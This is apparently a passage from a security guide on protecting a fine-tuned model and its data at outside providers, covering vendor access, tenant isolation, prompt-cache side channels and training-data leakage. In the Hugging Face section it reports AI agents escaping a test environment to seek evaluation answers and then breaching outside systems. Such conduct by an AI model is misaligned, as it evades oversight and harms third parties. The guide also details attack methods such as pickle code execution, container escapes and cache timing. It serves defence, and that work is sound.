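Stricter sign-in rules for Mercor's workers would probably not have stopped this attack, because the malicious code arrived inside software the company already used. Mercor would have lost less if it had stored less, especially interview recordings and screenshots that it no longer needed.

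LiteLLM's users suffered a separate attack in October 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company had accidentally published a master key in May. It noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker later used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and release a version that stole credentials. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of that version in roughly two hours. A customer makes much the same mistake when it removes a contractor from a staff list but leaves their login working.

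### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to selected companies. On 22 April the company confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments. It had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed anything more.

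Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. The source said that a handful of users in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

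Anthropic hasn't confirmed a connection to the breach at Mercor, and in Bloomberg's account the group also needed the contractor's access. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in writing that the Mercor breach caused a breach at Anthropic. VKTR describes the contractor as a current employee of one of Anthropic's vendors. If that's right, closing the accounts of people who had left would have made no difference.

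It is unclear how Anthropic's investigation ended. EM360Tech listed what remained unknown, including how long the access lasted, what the users asked, whether they kept the answers and whether they reached other unreleased models. None of this seems to have been made public since. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes months of security work but doesn't mention the case.

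Nobody has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article uses the word "leaked". When someone uses a model without permission, their prompts go to the developer's machines, so the developer can record them, block some of them and cut off the account. The developer can't withdraw the model from someone who has the weights. That person can run it on their own machines for as long as they like, train away its refusals and pass copies to others. Unauthorised use can still do harm, since a user can find a software flaw or collect answers to train another model before losing access.

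David Lindner of the security firm Contrast Security told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 or so approved companies, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He also claimed, without offering evidence, that China must already have the model. His first point is persuasive, because a developer can vet 40 companies much more easily than all their staff and contractors.

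Knowing a model's address shouldn't be enough to gain access to it. If Bloomberg's source is right, the group guessed an address and some server then accepted the contractor's access. The server should check whether the contractor currently has a task involving that model. Looking for suspicious prompts would have helped less, because the group reportedly stuck to harmless jobs such as building simple websites, which Tom's Hardware says it did to avoid attention.

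### Knowing who has signed in

The insurer can enforce the following controls itself when vendors' staff enter its own systems. When a provider's engineers open the insurer's data on the provider's platform, the insurer has to negotiate the controls into the contract and ask for the records. Some large cloud companies sell a setting that makes their staff wait for approval before opening the customer's data.

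The first control is a named account for each person, which lets the insurer see who opened a file and remove one engineer's access without locking out the rest. Vendors tend to undermine this control by sharing a login between shifts. To check for sharing, the insurer can ask the vendor each month for a list of staff assigned to its work and compare it with the active logins. It can also look for accounts used from two cities at once.

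The next control is phishing-resistant sign-in, usually with a passkey or a small security key that plugs into the computer. The device holds a private key and signs a message tied to the actual address of the site being visited. If an engineer tries to sign in to a fake site, the signature is for the wrong address and the real site rejects it. A code from a phone doesn't protect against this attack, because the fake site can pass the code on to the real one.

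Attackers get around these keys by stealing the token that the browser stores after sign-in, or by choosing a weaker method that the system still allows, such as a text message. The insurer should therefore try to sign in to a test account without the key. The sign-in log should also contain no successful sign-ins by a weaker method.

### Opening access for one session

Under session approval, an engineer's account normally has no access to the insurer's data. The engineer requests access to a particular system for a stated time and gives a reason. Someone else approves the request, and access ends automatically when the time runs out. In its August post, Anthropic reports a step in this direction, saying it cut the number of people and programs with standing (permanent) access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the cut was.

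Approval becomes a weaker control as approvers get bored. Somebody who has granted 300 reasonable requests will probably grant the next one without reading it, and engineers learn to ask for eight hours of access when they need one. Anthropic found a similar problem in its reviews of training environments, where people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. If approvers are reading the requests, the log should show some refusals and some requests granted for less time than asked. The insurer should also check that access expires by trying to use a permission a minute after it should have ended.

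The engineer should work from a managed workstation, a computer that the vendor or customer configures and keeps updated. This makes it harder for malware to steal the sign-in token, and the owner can block downloads and USB drives. Labelling firms often hire people who work at home on their own computers, so they tend to ask for exceptions. A common compromise is a remote desktop that the insurer runs, which keeps the files on the insurer's machine. Malware on the worker's own computer can still capture the screen, and anyone can photograph it with a phone. The insurer can test this control by trying to sign in from an unregistered computer, which the system should refuse.

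A willing insider can get around many of these controls. For example, the contractor in Bloomberg's account could have typed other people's prompts on an approved machine and sent them the answers. That would have been slower than sharing access, and it would have left records under the contractor's own name.

### Limiting what people see and take away

Session recording stores what a person typed and opened, and often a video of the screen. It deters casual snooping and lets investigators see which records someone read. It stops very little during the session unless software watches for unusual actions and can end the session.

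Few companies watch many of their session recordings. The insurer's 240 hours of sessions a month would take about six working weeks to view in full, and even a 5% sample takes 12 hours. Anthropic says it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. In July it disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems from a misconfigured third-party environment. A company that samples contractors' sessions can miss a bad one in the same way.

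Recordings are also sensitive. If the allegations against Mercor are true, the thieves took screenshots the company had collected by monitoring its workers. The insurer should store recordings apart from the systems they show and delete them after perhaps 30 days unless they are needed for an investigation. To check that recording works, it can pick a few sessions from the sign-in log and ask for their recordings. If one is missing, either the recorder failed or someone got in by a route it doesn't cover.

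Masking replaces names, bank details and similar fields with stand-ins before the engineer sees them, so a dishonest engineer or an intruder in the session gets less sensitive data. It misses some names in free text, which the insurer can test for by planting a few invented claimants in the data and searching for their names in the masked version. Masking also becomes less effective over time if engineers find masked data inconvenient and managers start unmasking whole files on request, so the insurer should count how many records it unmasks each month.

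Exporting weights should have a stricter rule than reading logs, because nobody can take the copy back. With two-person approval, one person requests the export and another approves it. The system sends the files only if both have signed in separately, so one stolen account is not enough. The rule fails if an administrator can create the second account or switch off the check, or if the weights can leave by another route, such as a backup. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, which closes some of those routes. The insurer can ask its host for a list of every export of its adapter and compare it with the approvals. It can also request an export without a second person's approval, which should fail.

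### Calling back before a reset

All the sign-in controls depend on the help desk, because a help desk worker who registers a new security key for an impostor gives that person access to the account. The main defence against impostors like the one at Marks and Spencer is for the help desk to call the employee back on the number already on file.

An attacker may change the number on file, or persuade the phone company to move the employee's number to another phone, so the help desk should not rely on a number that changed within the past week or so. More often, staff break the rule under pressure, because the caller says a director is waiting or because the vendor pays them by the number of calls they finish. Outsourced staff are especially easy to deceive because they don't know the employees' voices.

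A caller can also keep trying. If each worker wrongly skips the call-back 5% of the time, an attacker who makes ten calls succeeds with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The desk should record refused resets where every worker can see them, so that the third call about the same account raises suspicion. As evidence that the rule works, every reset should have a matching outgoing call, and the insurer should hire people to make test calls. The insurer needs a fair number of these, because a desk that correctly refuses 20 test callers in a row could still be letting through as many as one in seven.

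### One support session from request to expiry

Suppose the insurer's summaries start cutting off mid-sentence, and the host needs to look at its request logs. The times and numbers below are invented.

| Time | What happens | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | The insurer reports that summaries have been breaking off since noon | Ticket with a number |
| 14:20 | A host engineer asks to read the logs from 12:00 to 14:00, for two hours | Name, ticket number, data wanted, duration, reason |
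| 14:27 | The insurer's duty manager checks the ticket and approves 45 minutes | Approver's name, time, shortened duration |
| 14:30 | The engineer signs in with a security key from a managed laptop | Account, key, device, network address, start time |
| 14:31 | The engineer opens 40 masked requests | Each search, the 40 identifiers, the screen recording |
| 14:50 | The engineer suspects that apostrophes in names cause the fault and asks to unmask two requests | The two identifiers and the reason |
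| 14:54 | The duty manager approves | Approver's name and time |
| 15:08 | The engineer confirms the fault and sends a fix through the host's normal release process | Note on the ticket, code change |
| 15:15 | The system removes the permission and closes the connection | End time |
| 15:16 | An automatic test tries the old session token, and the host refuses it | The refusal |
| 10:00 next day | A colleague of the duty manager compares the records | Reviewer's name and findings |

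The reviewer checks that the engineer opened only those 40 requests and unmasked only two, and that nothing happened after 15:15. The search log should come from the host's storage system rather than the engineer's own notes. The reviewer also looks for logged access that has no ticket, because an intruder is unlikely to have filed one.

The engineer could read the logs but not change the model, so an intruder who took over the engineer's session couldn't have altered or exported the adapter.

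### When support can't wait

Engineers object that these controls slow urgent repairs. In the example, the engineer waited ten minutes to start and four more for the unmasked requests. That hardly matters for claim summaries, which adjusters can do without for an afternoon. But at three in the morning the duty manager may be asleep, and the ten-minute wait can become five hours. If the failed system handles payments or hospital records, the delay could do more harm than most intrusions. People who have been through such a delay also tend to create a permanent account for next time, which leaves the company worse off than a slightly looser rule would.

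The objection is strong if every session needs the same slow approval. The insurer can partly answer it with a rota, so that someone is always available to approve sessions. It can also approve some sessions in advance, for example by letting the host read masked logs for 30 minutes whenever the insurer has opened an urgent ticket.

Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, usually covers the remaining cases. The engineer uses an account set aside for emergencies and doesn't wait for approval. Opening the account alerts several people at once, and the session is still recorded and still expires after about an hour. Someone who wasn't involved reviews the session the next working day. The insurer replaces the account's credentials after each use.

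That account is a tempting target because it bypasses approval. It should have its own security key, stored apart from the engineers' usual ones, and only the rights a repair requires. Reviewing a session the next day is too late to stop an attacker as fast as Storm-0940, so whoever gets the alert must be able to close the session immediately.

Emergency access most often fails because engineers learn that it's quicker than asking for approval. The insurer should count the uses each month. If the emergency account is opened twice a year, it is probably being used as intended, but if a third of support sessions go through it, the normal approval process is too slow and needs fixing. The emergency procedure should not allow weights to be exported, because it's hard to think of an outage that a host could repair only by sending a customer's model somewhere else.

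## Checking that customers on a shared platform are separated

Controls on staff accounts don't protect the insurer's adapter from other customers, who can upload files and run them on machines that may also hold the adapter. Several layers of separation should keep them from reaching it. The insurer can't see most of these layers, but it can ask the provider precise questions about them and test a few from its own accounts.

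### The layers, and what crosses when one fails

Hosts that put many customers on one machine usually run each customer's program in a container, which packages the program with the files it needs. Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there, or in the software that starts containers, can give one customer control of the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker has fewer and better-guarded ways to break out of it.

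| Layer | What it should do | What crosses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | Let each customer open only its own files, models and jobs | Whatever the wrong permission covers, without a break-in |
| Containers | Keep programs on one machine apart | Files, keys and memory of every program on the machine |
| Virtual machines | Give each customer a separate operating system | The same, though such flaws are rarer |
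| Networks | Stop customers' programs from connecting to each other or to internal services | Internal databases and stores of program files |
| Storage | Keep each customer's files under separate access rules | Datasets, checkpoints and adapters |
| GPU memory | Clear one customer's numbers before the next customer's program runs | Fragments of prompts, answers or weights |
| Prompt caches | Reuse earlier work only for the customer who sent it | Whether somebody recently sent a particular text |

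Some separation failures leak much more than others. A wrong permission can expose a customer's whole adapter, while a shared prompt cache mostly lets an attacker check whether a guess about another customer's prompt is correct.

### Files that run code

AI platforms are more exposed than they look because files that seem to hold only data can contain code. Pickle, an older but common format for saving models, can include instructions that Python runs while loading the file, so a provider that loads a stranger's pickle file may be running a stranger's program. The newer safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and their labels, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. Datasets can also come with a loading script, and the evaluators that customers write for fine-tuning are themselves programs. Malicious code of this kind attacks the machine that runs it, unlike a backdoor,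 which changes the model's answers.

Providers can't easily ban pickle because customers have years of models saved in it. According to Wiz, Hugging Face in 2024 scanned uploaded pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but would still run them.

*AI-as-a-Service Providers* (The Hacker News, April 2024) reports that Wiz researchers added code to a copy of GPT-2, a small public model, uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model and asked the service to run it. The code ran inside a container as the model loaded. From there, it could obtain the identity of the underlying machine, which gave access to secrets in the wider cluster (a group of machines that run containers together). Wiz says it could have reached other customers' models this way.

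The Wiz researchers also found a weakness in Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts users' applications. The platform isolated running applications fairly well, but while building an application it connected to an internal store of finished programs that also served other customers. The store's permissions were so broad that Wiz could have replaced another customer's program with its own.

Wiz recommended blocking containers from obtaining the machine's identity and requiring a login for the internal store. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that Wiz and Hugging Face worked together to mitigate both problems. Hugging Face also began using Wiz's scanning product, so Wiz gained commercially from the work.

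In 2024 Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found a similar problem on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. According to its report, *ModeLeak*, customers could include their own code in a tuning job, and that code ran under a service account that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's project and read its database tables. Someone with permission only to create tuning jobs could use one to reach all of that data.

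The researchers also deployed a malicious model and used it to copy every other model deployed in the same project. Google's console had greyed out the export button for tuned language models, but they copied the adapter files from the underlying storage. Google has fixed both flaws.

These flaws gave access to other models in the same customer's project, but not to other customers' models. They would have hurt the insurer if an employee had downloaded a poisoned model from a public site and deployed it in the same project as the claims adapter. The insurer should test downloaded models in a separate project that contains nothing valuable.

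### The malicious dataset of July 2026

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face through a dataset with code hidden in it. Hugging Face's processing software ran the code by two routes that the company has since closed. From there, the intruder gained control of the host machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

The path closely resembles the one Wiz demonstrated two years earlier. In both cases, uploaded code ran in a confined environment but could reach credentials that gave access to much more. Blocking one way to run uploaded code helps only until someone finds another, so a platform should also keep powerful credentials away from any machine that opens customers' files.

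The intruder reached internal datasets and service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. This is reassuring for people who download from the site, because a poisoned package could have spread to many of them, but less so for customers with private data, since an intruder can read files without changing them. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

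At that point Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that the agents were OpenAI's. They had escaped from a closed test environment and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation they were taking. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18 July and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Nobody seems to have planned the intrusion for profit, but a criminal could have used the same kind of dataset.

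The agents also ran code at Modal Labs, which rents out computing power for AI work. A Modal customer had left open an address that let anyone on the internet use its sandboxes, closed-off environments for running untrusted code. Modal's chief technology officer told Nolan that the platform itself was not compromised. If he is right, the separation between customers worked, because the customer's mistake exposed only its own sandboxes.

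### Flaws in the GPU and its software

On many AI platforms, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use the host machine's GPUs, and part of it runs with full control of the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that let a specially prepared container gain that control. On a shared machine, the container's owner could then have stolen or altered every other customer's models and data.

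Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, so the insurer can ask a host which version it runs and when it upgraded.

There seem to be no public reports of attacks using the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the official record of the flaw, includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". But the assessment dates from 18 July 2025, three days after the bulletin, so it doesn't cover any later attacks.

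Wiz had disclosed another escape from the same toolkit in 2024. It also says that similar flaws gave it access to sensitive customer data at DigitalOcean and Replicate, another model host. It advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Two escapes from one widely used component in about a year strongly support that advice.

Data can also stay behind in the GPU. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed in *LeftoverLocals* that on some Apple, Qualcomm and AMD GPUs, one program could read what another had left in a small, fast area of memory. They used this to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model, even from a separate container. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that one AMD graphics card leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of work, or about 181 megabytes for one query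 to a model with 7 billion weights. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that runs only one program on the GPU at a time and clears leftover data before the next one starts. The researchers didn't list NVIDIA among the affected makers, and most AI hosts use NVIDIA's GPUs, so probably few of the hosts' customers were at risk.

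Researchers have also corrupted GPU memory instead of reading it. A program that rapidly accesses the same rows of memory can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit there flips, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto did this on an NVIDIA A6000 in an attack called GPUHammer. One well-placed flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. Error correction in the GPU's memory repairs single flips, and NVIDIA advised customers to switch it on. This kind of attack would ruin the insurer's summaries but wouldn't steal its adapter.

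To read leftover memory or flip bits, an attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. That is possible at a host that rents out shares of a GPU, but not at one that only accepts prompts. As far as the public record shows, both attacks have been carried out only in research.

### Timing a shared prompt cache

A customer who can only send prompts may still learn about other customers' prompts from a shared cache. A model processes the prompt before it answers, and its intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can store the results for those tokens from the first prompt and reuse them for the second, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, a quick start suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

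An attacker who has a document that may have leaked from the insurer could send it to the insurer's host and see whether the answer starts quickly. If it does, somebody using that cache is probably working with the same document, though the attacker can't tell who.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the team measured how long the first token of the answer took to arrive. They also timed random prompts that nobody had sent before, for comparison. They collected 250 measurements of each kind and compared the two sets with a statistical test. They counted a provider as caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100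 million tests.

The team detected caching at eight providers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for tasks such as search. Customers using OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within their own organisation, as the companies' documentation said. At least five providers made changes after the team contacted them.

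Confirming a guess is much easier than recovering an unknown prompt. In principle, an attacker could extend the known beginning of a prompt one token at a time and keep whichever guess hits the cache, but Gu and colleagues couldn't make this work reliably. One wrong token ruins every later guess, and the cache also stores each guess, so the attacker can't simply repeat a doubtful measurement.

Other researchers have extracted prompts under more favourable conditions. An attack called InputSnatch recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical test, according to Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*. Abu Bakar's own experiments suggest that results from quiet servers exaggerate the danger. They measured how well timing separates cached from uncached prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.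 The test server scored 0.650 with only its normal traffic. The score fell to 0.531 when extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, then rose to 0.574 under constant load.

Most of these tests ran on one machine with a fairly small model, and two trials with different serving software were inconclusive. Abu Bakar also doesn't claim that a busy server is a defence. An attacker can wait until the server is quiet, and some providers report the number of cached tokens with each answer for billing, which gives the attacker the result directly, however noisy the timing is.

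### Relays that undo the separation

More recent tests suggest that providers have largely stopped sharing caches between accounts, but that some resellers reintroduce the problem. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) used Gu and colleagues' method to test OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Accounts that connected directly no longer shared a cache, so Fireworks had apparently fixed the problem found in 2024.

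Fahey then sent prompts through OpenRouter, a relay that sells access to many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter normally signs in to the model provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as a single customer. Cache sharing returned at all three providers. Groq reported cache hits in all the tests between accounts, OpenAI reported them in 4.8% of the tests, and Fireworks showed a clear difference in timing. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied its own provider key to OpenRouter.

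Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025. The problem was still there the following summer, when *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 of 28 popular closed models on the service. It confirmed sharing between accounts for 12 models, which carried about a third of the traffic to all 28. The accounts were separate for one model on the route tested. The results for the other 11 were unclear, so the number of models with sharing may be well above 12.

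They also ran five gateway programs that companies can host themselves, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. An insurer that runs such a gateway for its departments may therefore let one department test guesses about another's prompts.

On one live route, Sun and colleagues managed to read eight words in a row that a second account had sent. Each word came from a list of four, which makes

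4⁸ = 65,536

possible sequences. Ordinary text is much harder, because the attacker may have to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Still, Gu and colleagues had been unable to do even this much.

The researchers owned all the accounts in these experiments, and there doesn't seem to be a public case of a criminal using the method. The lack of public cases isn't strong evidence that no one has used it, because the attack consists of ordinary paid requests and a victim would probably never notice it.

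As *Mirage* (2026) notes, giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak but loses the savings from prompt beginnings that customers share. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because strangers rarely send the same long text. Coding agents have weakened that argument because they start their requests with long public instructions, which ran from 1,559 to 8,794 tokens in the examples Sun and colleagues collected. Sun and colleagues propose sharing only the public part and separating the rest, which raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5% in their model. Avoiding an increase that small hardly justifies a relay leaving its customers' prompts in one cache.

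The insurer can avoid the problem by connecting to the model provider directly or by giving the relay its own provider key.

### What to ask the provider

A provider may say that it keeps customers "logically separated", which could mean almost anything. The insurer needs questions that have checkable answers.

| Question | Acceptable evidence |
|---|---|
| Do other customers' programs run on machines that hold our data, and does a virtual machine separate them from us? | A system description that names the barrier, and a penetration test that started inside another customer's container |
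| What do you do with uploaded pickle files and dataset scripts? | A written rule to reject them, or to open them in a temporary virtual machine that holds no useful credentials |
| Which identity does our tuning job use, and what can it open? | The list of permissions, confirmed by a test |
| Which version of the NVIDIA toolkit do you run? | The version number and the date of the last upgrade |
| Do you clear GPU memory between customers, and is error correction on? | The settings, and the maker's security bulletins for that GPU |
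| Who shares our prompt cache? | Documentation that names the level, such as account or organisation, confirmed by a test |

Documentation alone doesn't always establish how caches are separated. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own service and by organisation on Google's cloud, but Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* describes the caches for Anthropic's models as unique to each project. One of the two accounts may be out of date. A customer with several projects can test whether those projects share a cache.

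### Tests on the customer's own accounts

The insurer should use only its own accounts and data, and check that the provider's terms allow the tests. Trying to break out of a container or scanning the provider's internal network is an attack unless the provider has agreed to it in writing.

In the simplest test, the insurer uses two accounts registered as separate customers. It uses account A to upload a file of invented claims and train a small adapter. It then uses account B to try to open the file, the training job and the adapter by their identifiers. The platform should refuse each request, preferably with the same message it gives for an identifier that doesn't exist, so that account B can't learn which items exist.

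If the platform lets customers run their own training scripts, the insurer can also check whether a tuning job can reach files it doesn't need. It puts a decoy file in its own storage, in a folder the job doesn't need, and has the script try to read it. On Vertex AI in 2024, the script would have been able to read the file.

For the prompt cache, Sun and colleagues use four requests. Account A sends about 2,000 tokens of new random text, and account B sends the same text. A then repeats it, and B sends a different random text. The number of cached tokens in each answer shows what happened:

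| Result | A sends text | B sends same text | A repeats text | B sends other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | 0 | 0 | About 2,000 | 0 |
| Shared cache | 0 | About 2,000 | About 2,000 | 0 |
| Test failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's repeat is essential because it shows whether the cache was working. If the repeat doesn't hit the cache, B's zero doesn't show that the customers are separated. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, customers have to request caching, entries last five minutes by default, and the newest models cache only prompts of at least 512 tokens. The `cache_read_input_tokens` field gives the number of tokens read from the cache.

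One clean run isn't enough, because requests may go to different servers with separate caches. Suppose B hits the cache 4.8% of the time, as Fahey found for OpenAI's model through OpenRouter. The chance that 20 runs all miss it is

0.952²⁰ ≈ 37%

The insurer would need 61 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit. Each run sends four requests of 2,000 tokens, so the test would use 488,000 tokens and cost about $1.50 at $3 per million. If the provider doesn't report cached tokens, the insurer has to measure response times, as Gu and colleagues did. Their largest tests used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on cheap models.

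### When to pay for a dedicated machine

A dedicated machine protects a customer only against attacks that start on the same machine. Most such attacks are known only from research, while the intrusion at Hugging Face spread through credentials that gave access to other machines.

| Leak | Known use in an attack | Would a dedicated machine stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in an uploaded dataset, followed by stolen credentials | Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, if the credentials also open the dedicated machine |
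| Tuning job with too many permissions | None known; researchers showed it on Vertex AI | No |
| Escape from a container through the NVIDIA toolkit | None known | Yes, if the customer has the whole server |
| Leftover or corrupted GPU memory | None known | Yes |
| Shared prompt cache | None known | Yes, if the machine keeps its own cache |

The insurer doesn't need a dedicated machine if it only sends prompts to an open model at a host that runs no customers' code. The main remaining leak is the prompt cache, and separating or disabling it is much cheaper than renting a dedicated machine. The case for a dedicated machine is stronger if the host runs other customers' containers beside the insurer's adapter or training data with no virtual machine in between. A company whose main asset is its model should probably pay for dedicated machines anyway, because a new container escape could appear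 at any time.

The insurer needs only about 21 minutes of computing a day, so it could rent a whole machine for half an hour each day instead of around the clock. That takes a 48th of the hours and keeps other customers off the machine while the insurer's data is on it. The host then has to wipe the memory and disks before the next customer uses the machine.

"Dedicated" can also mean less than the customer expects. A host may sell one GPU in an eight-GPU server as dedicated while other customers' containers use the other seven. Someone who escaped from one of those containers would control the whole server, including the insurer's GPU, so the contract should specify a dedicated server.

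## Preparing a fine-tuning job and checking the model that comes back

Even on a dedicated server, the fine-tuning provider receives the insurer's training file and returns an adapter that the insurer can't fully inspect. The insurer has the most control before the job starts, when it decides what the file contains. While the job runs, the insurer depends on the provider's data handling, software and staff. Afterwards, it can run several checks on the adapter, but none can prove it is clean.

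### Cleaning the export

The export starts as 20,000 old claims with the summaries staff wrote for them. The insurer should first remove any credentials. An adjuster's notes may contain the password to a repair firm's website, or a link that opens a shared folder without a login. Software can search for known key formats and long random-looking strings. The insurer should also cancel any working key it finds, because other copies of the notes probably contain it.

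Next, the insurer replaces names, addresses, policy numbers and bank details with stand-ins such as "Claimant 1". The numbering should restart with each claim, so that nobody can link one person's claims. The summaries need the same replacements as the claims, because training teaches the model to write similar text.

The insurer then has to measure what its redaction software misses. Suppose two people each read the same 500 redacted claims. The first finds 9 that still identify someone, the second finds 8, and 6 claims are on both lists. The second reader caught 6 of the first reader's 9, or two thirds, so her 8 are probably about two thirds of the total:

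9 × 8 / 6 = 12

That is 2.4% of the sample, which suggests about 480 claims in the whole file. With a sample of 500, the true number could plausibly be from 280 to 830. The estimate is also probably low, because both readers tend to miss the same hard cases, such as a surname that is also an ordinary word. After improving the software, the insurer should measure again on 500 different claims, since the software will do better on the ones used to fix it.

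Using a smaller training file exposes less data. If 2,000 examples are enough to teach the model the house style, the same miss rate leaves about 48 identifiable claims in the file instead of 480.

### How a tuned model repeats its training data

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to output the text in its training file. After several passes over the file, a model given the start of an old claim may reproduce the rest, including a name that redaction missed.

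Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many of its training questions an ordinary fine-tuned model would repeat, as the baseline for a more serious attack described in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 5,000 questions and answers, then repeatedly asked it for questions it had seen in training. It reproduced 9.1% of those questions word for word. Some were short, common questions that it might have produced anyway, so the figure probably overstates how much it had memorised.

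A thief who has the adapter can do more than someone who can only send prompts. They can add it to the public base model and start generation at the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model writes the user's message. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to look for backdoors, and it also brings out harmless training examples. The thief can also test a guess by checking whether the adapter makes a particular sentence about a claimant much more probable. The insurer should therefore guard the adapter as carefully as the training file.

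An important training setting controls whether the model learns to predict the user's message as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that several common training programs, including Hugging Face's TRL, turn this on by default. In the insurer's file, the user's message is the claim. If the insurer turns the setting off, the model learns to predict only the summaries, which contain less personal detail.

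The insurer can measure the remaining leakage by planting invented claims in the file, each with a random nine-digit reference number in its summary. It then gives the tuned model the text before each number and checks whether the model produces the number. The chance of guessing one is one in a billion, so even one correct answer shows that the model has memorised part of the file.

### Whether differential privacy is worth its cost

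Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training files that differ by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one claim can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. People usually set δ well below one divided by the number of records, which here is 1 in 20,000. At ε = 1 the multiplier is 2.7, so an observer learns little about whether a given claim was in the file. At ε = 8 it is about 3,000, and at ε = 100 it has 44 digits, so it sets no practical limit.

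The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides individual examples, but also some of what the customer wants the model to learn.

Zhang and colleagues tried DP-SGD on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using 5,000 mathematics problems for training and 500 for testing. The model solved 14.0% of the test problems without DP-SGD, but only 1.2% with it at ε = 4 and 4.6% at ε = 100. Training with DP-SGD also took about one and a half times as much time and memory. In their extraction attack, DP-SGD cut the average overlap with real training questions from 51% to about 1%.

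This is one small experiment on a task the model already did badly. The overlap was almost as low at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection, so the model may have learned very little from the file. House style is easier to learn than mathematics, so the insurer might lose much less accuracy.

The guarantee also covers one record at a time. If someone has five claims in the file, the limit for that person is e^(5ε). At ε = 1, that is 148, compared with 2.7 for a person with one claim. The guarantee protects only the output of training, so an intruder at the provider can still copy the file.

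For the insurer, careful redaction and a smaller file are probably a better use of effort than differential privacy. Differential privacy makes more sense for records that redaction can't make anonymous, such as detailed medical histories, especially if outsiders will use the finished model. In that case, the customer should run the training itself or get strong evidence of the settings, because it can't tell from an adapter whether the provider added the noise.

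### What someone controlling the provider can change

An intruder or dishonest employee with control of the provider could tamper with the job in four places.

| Target | Example of tampering | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add a few dozen examples that contain a trigger | Repeat the job elsewhere with the original file |
| Training code | Train on a second, hidden file | Repeat the job, or use attestation |
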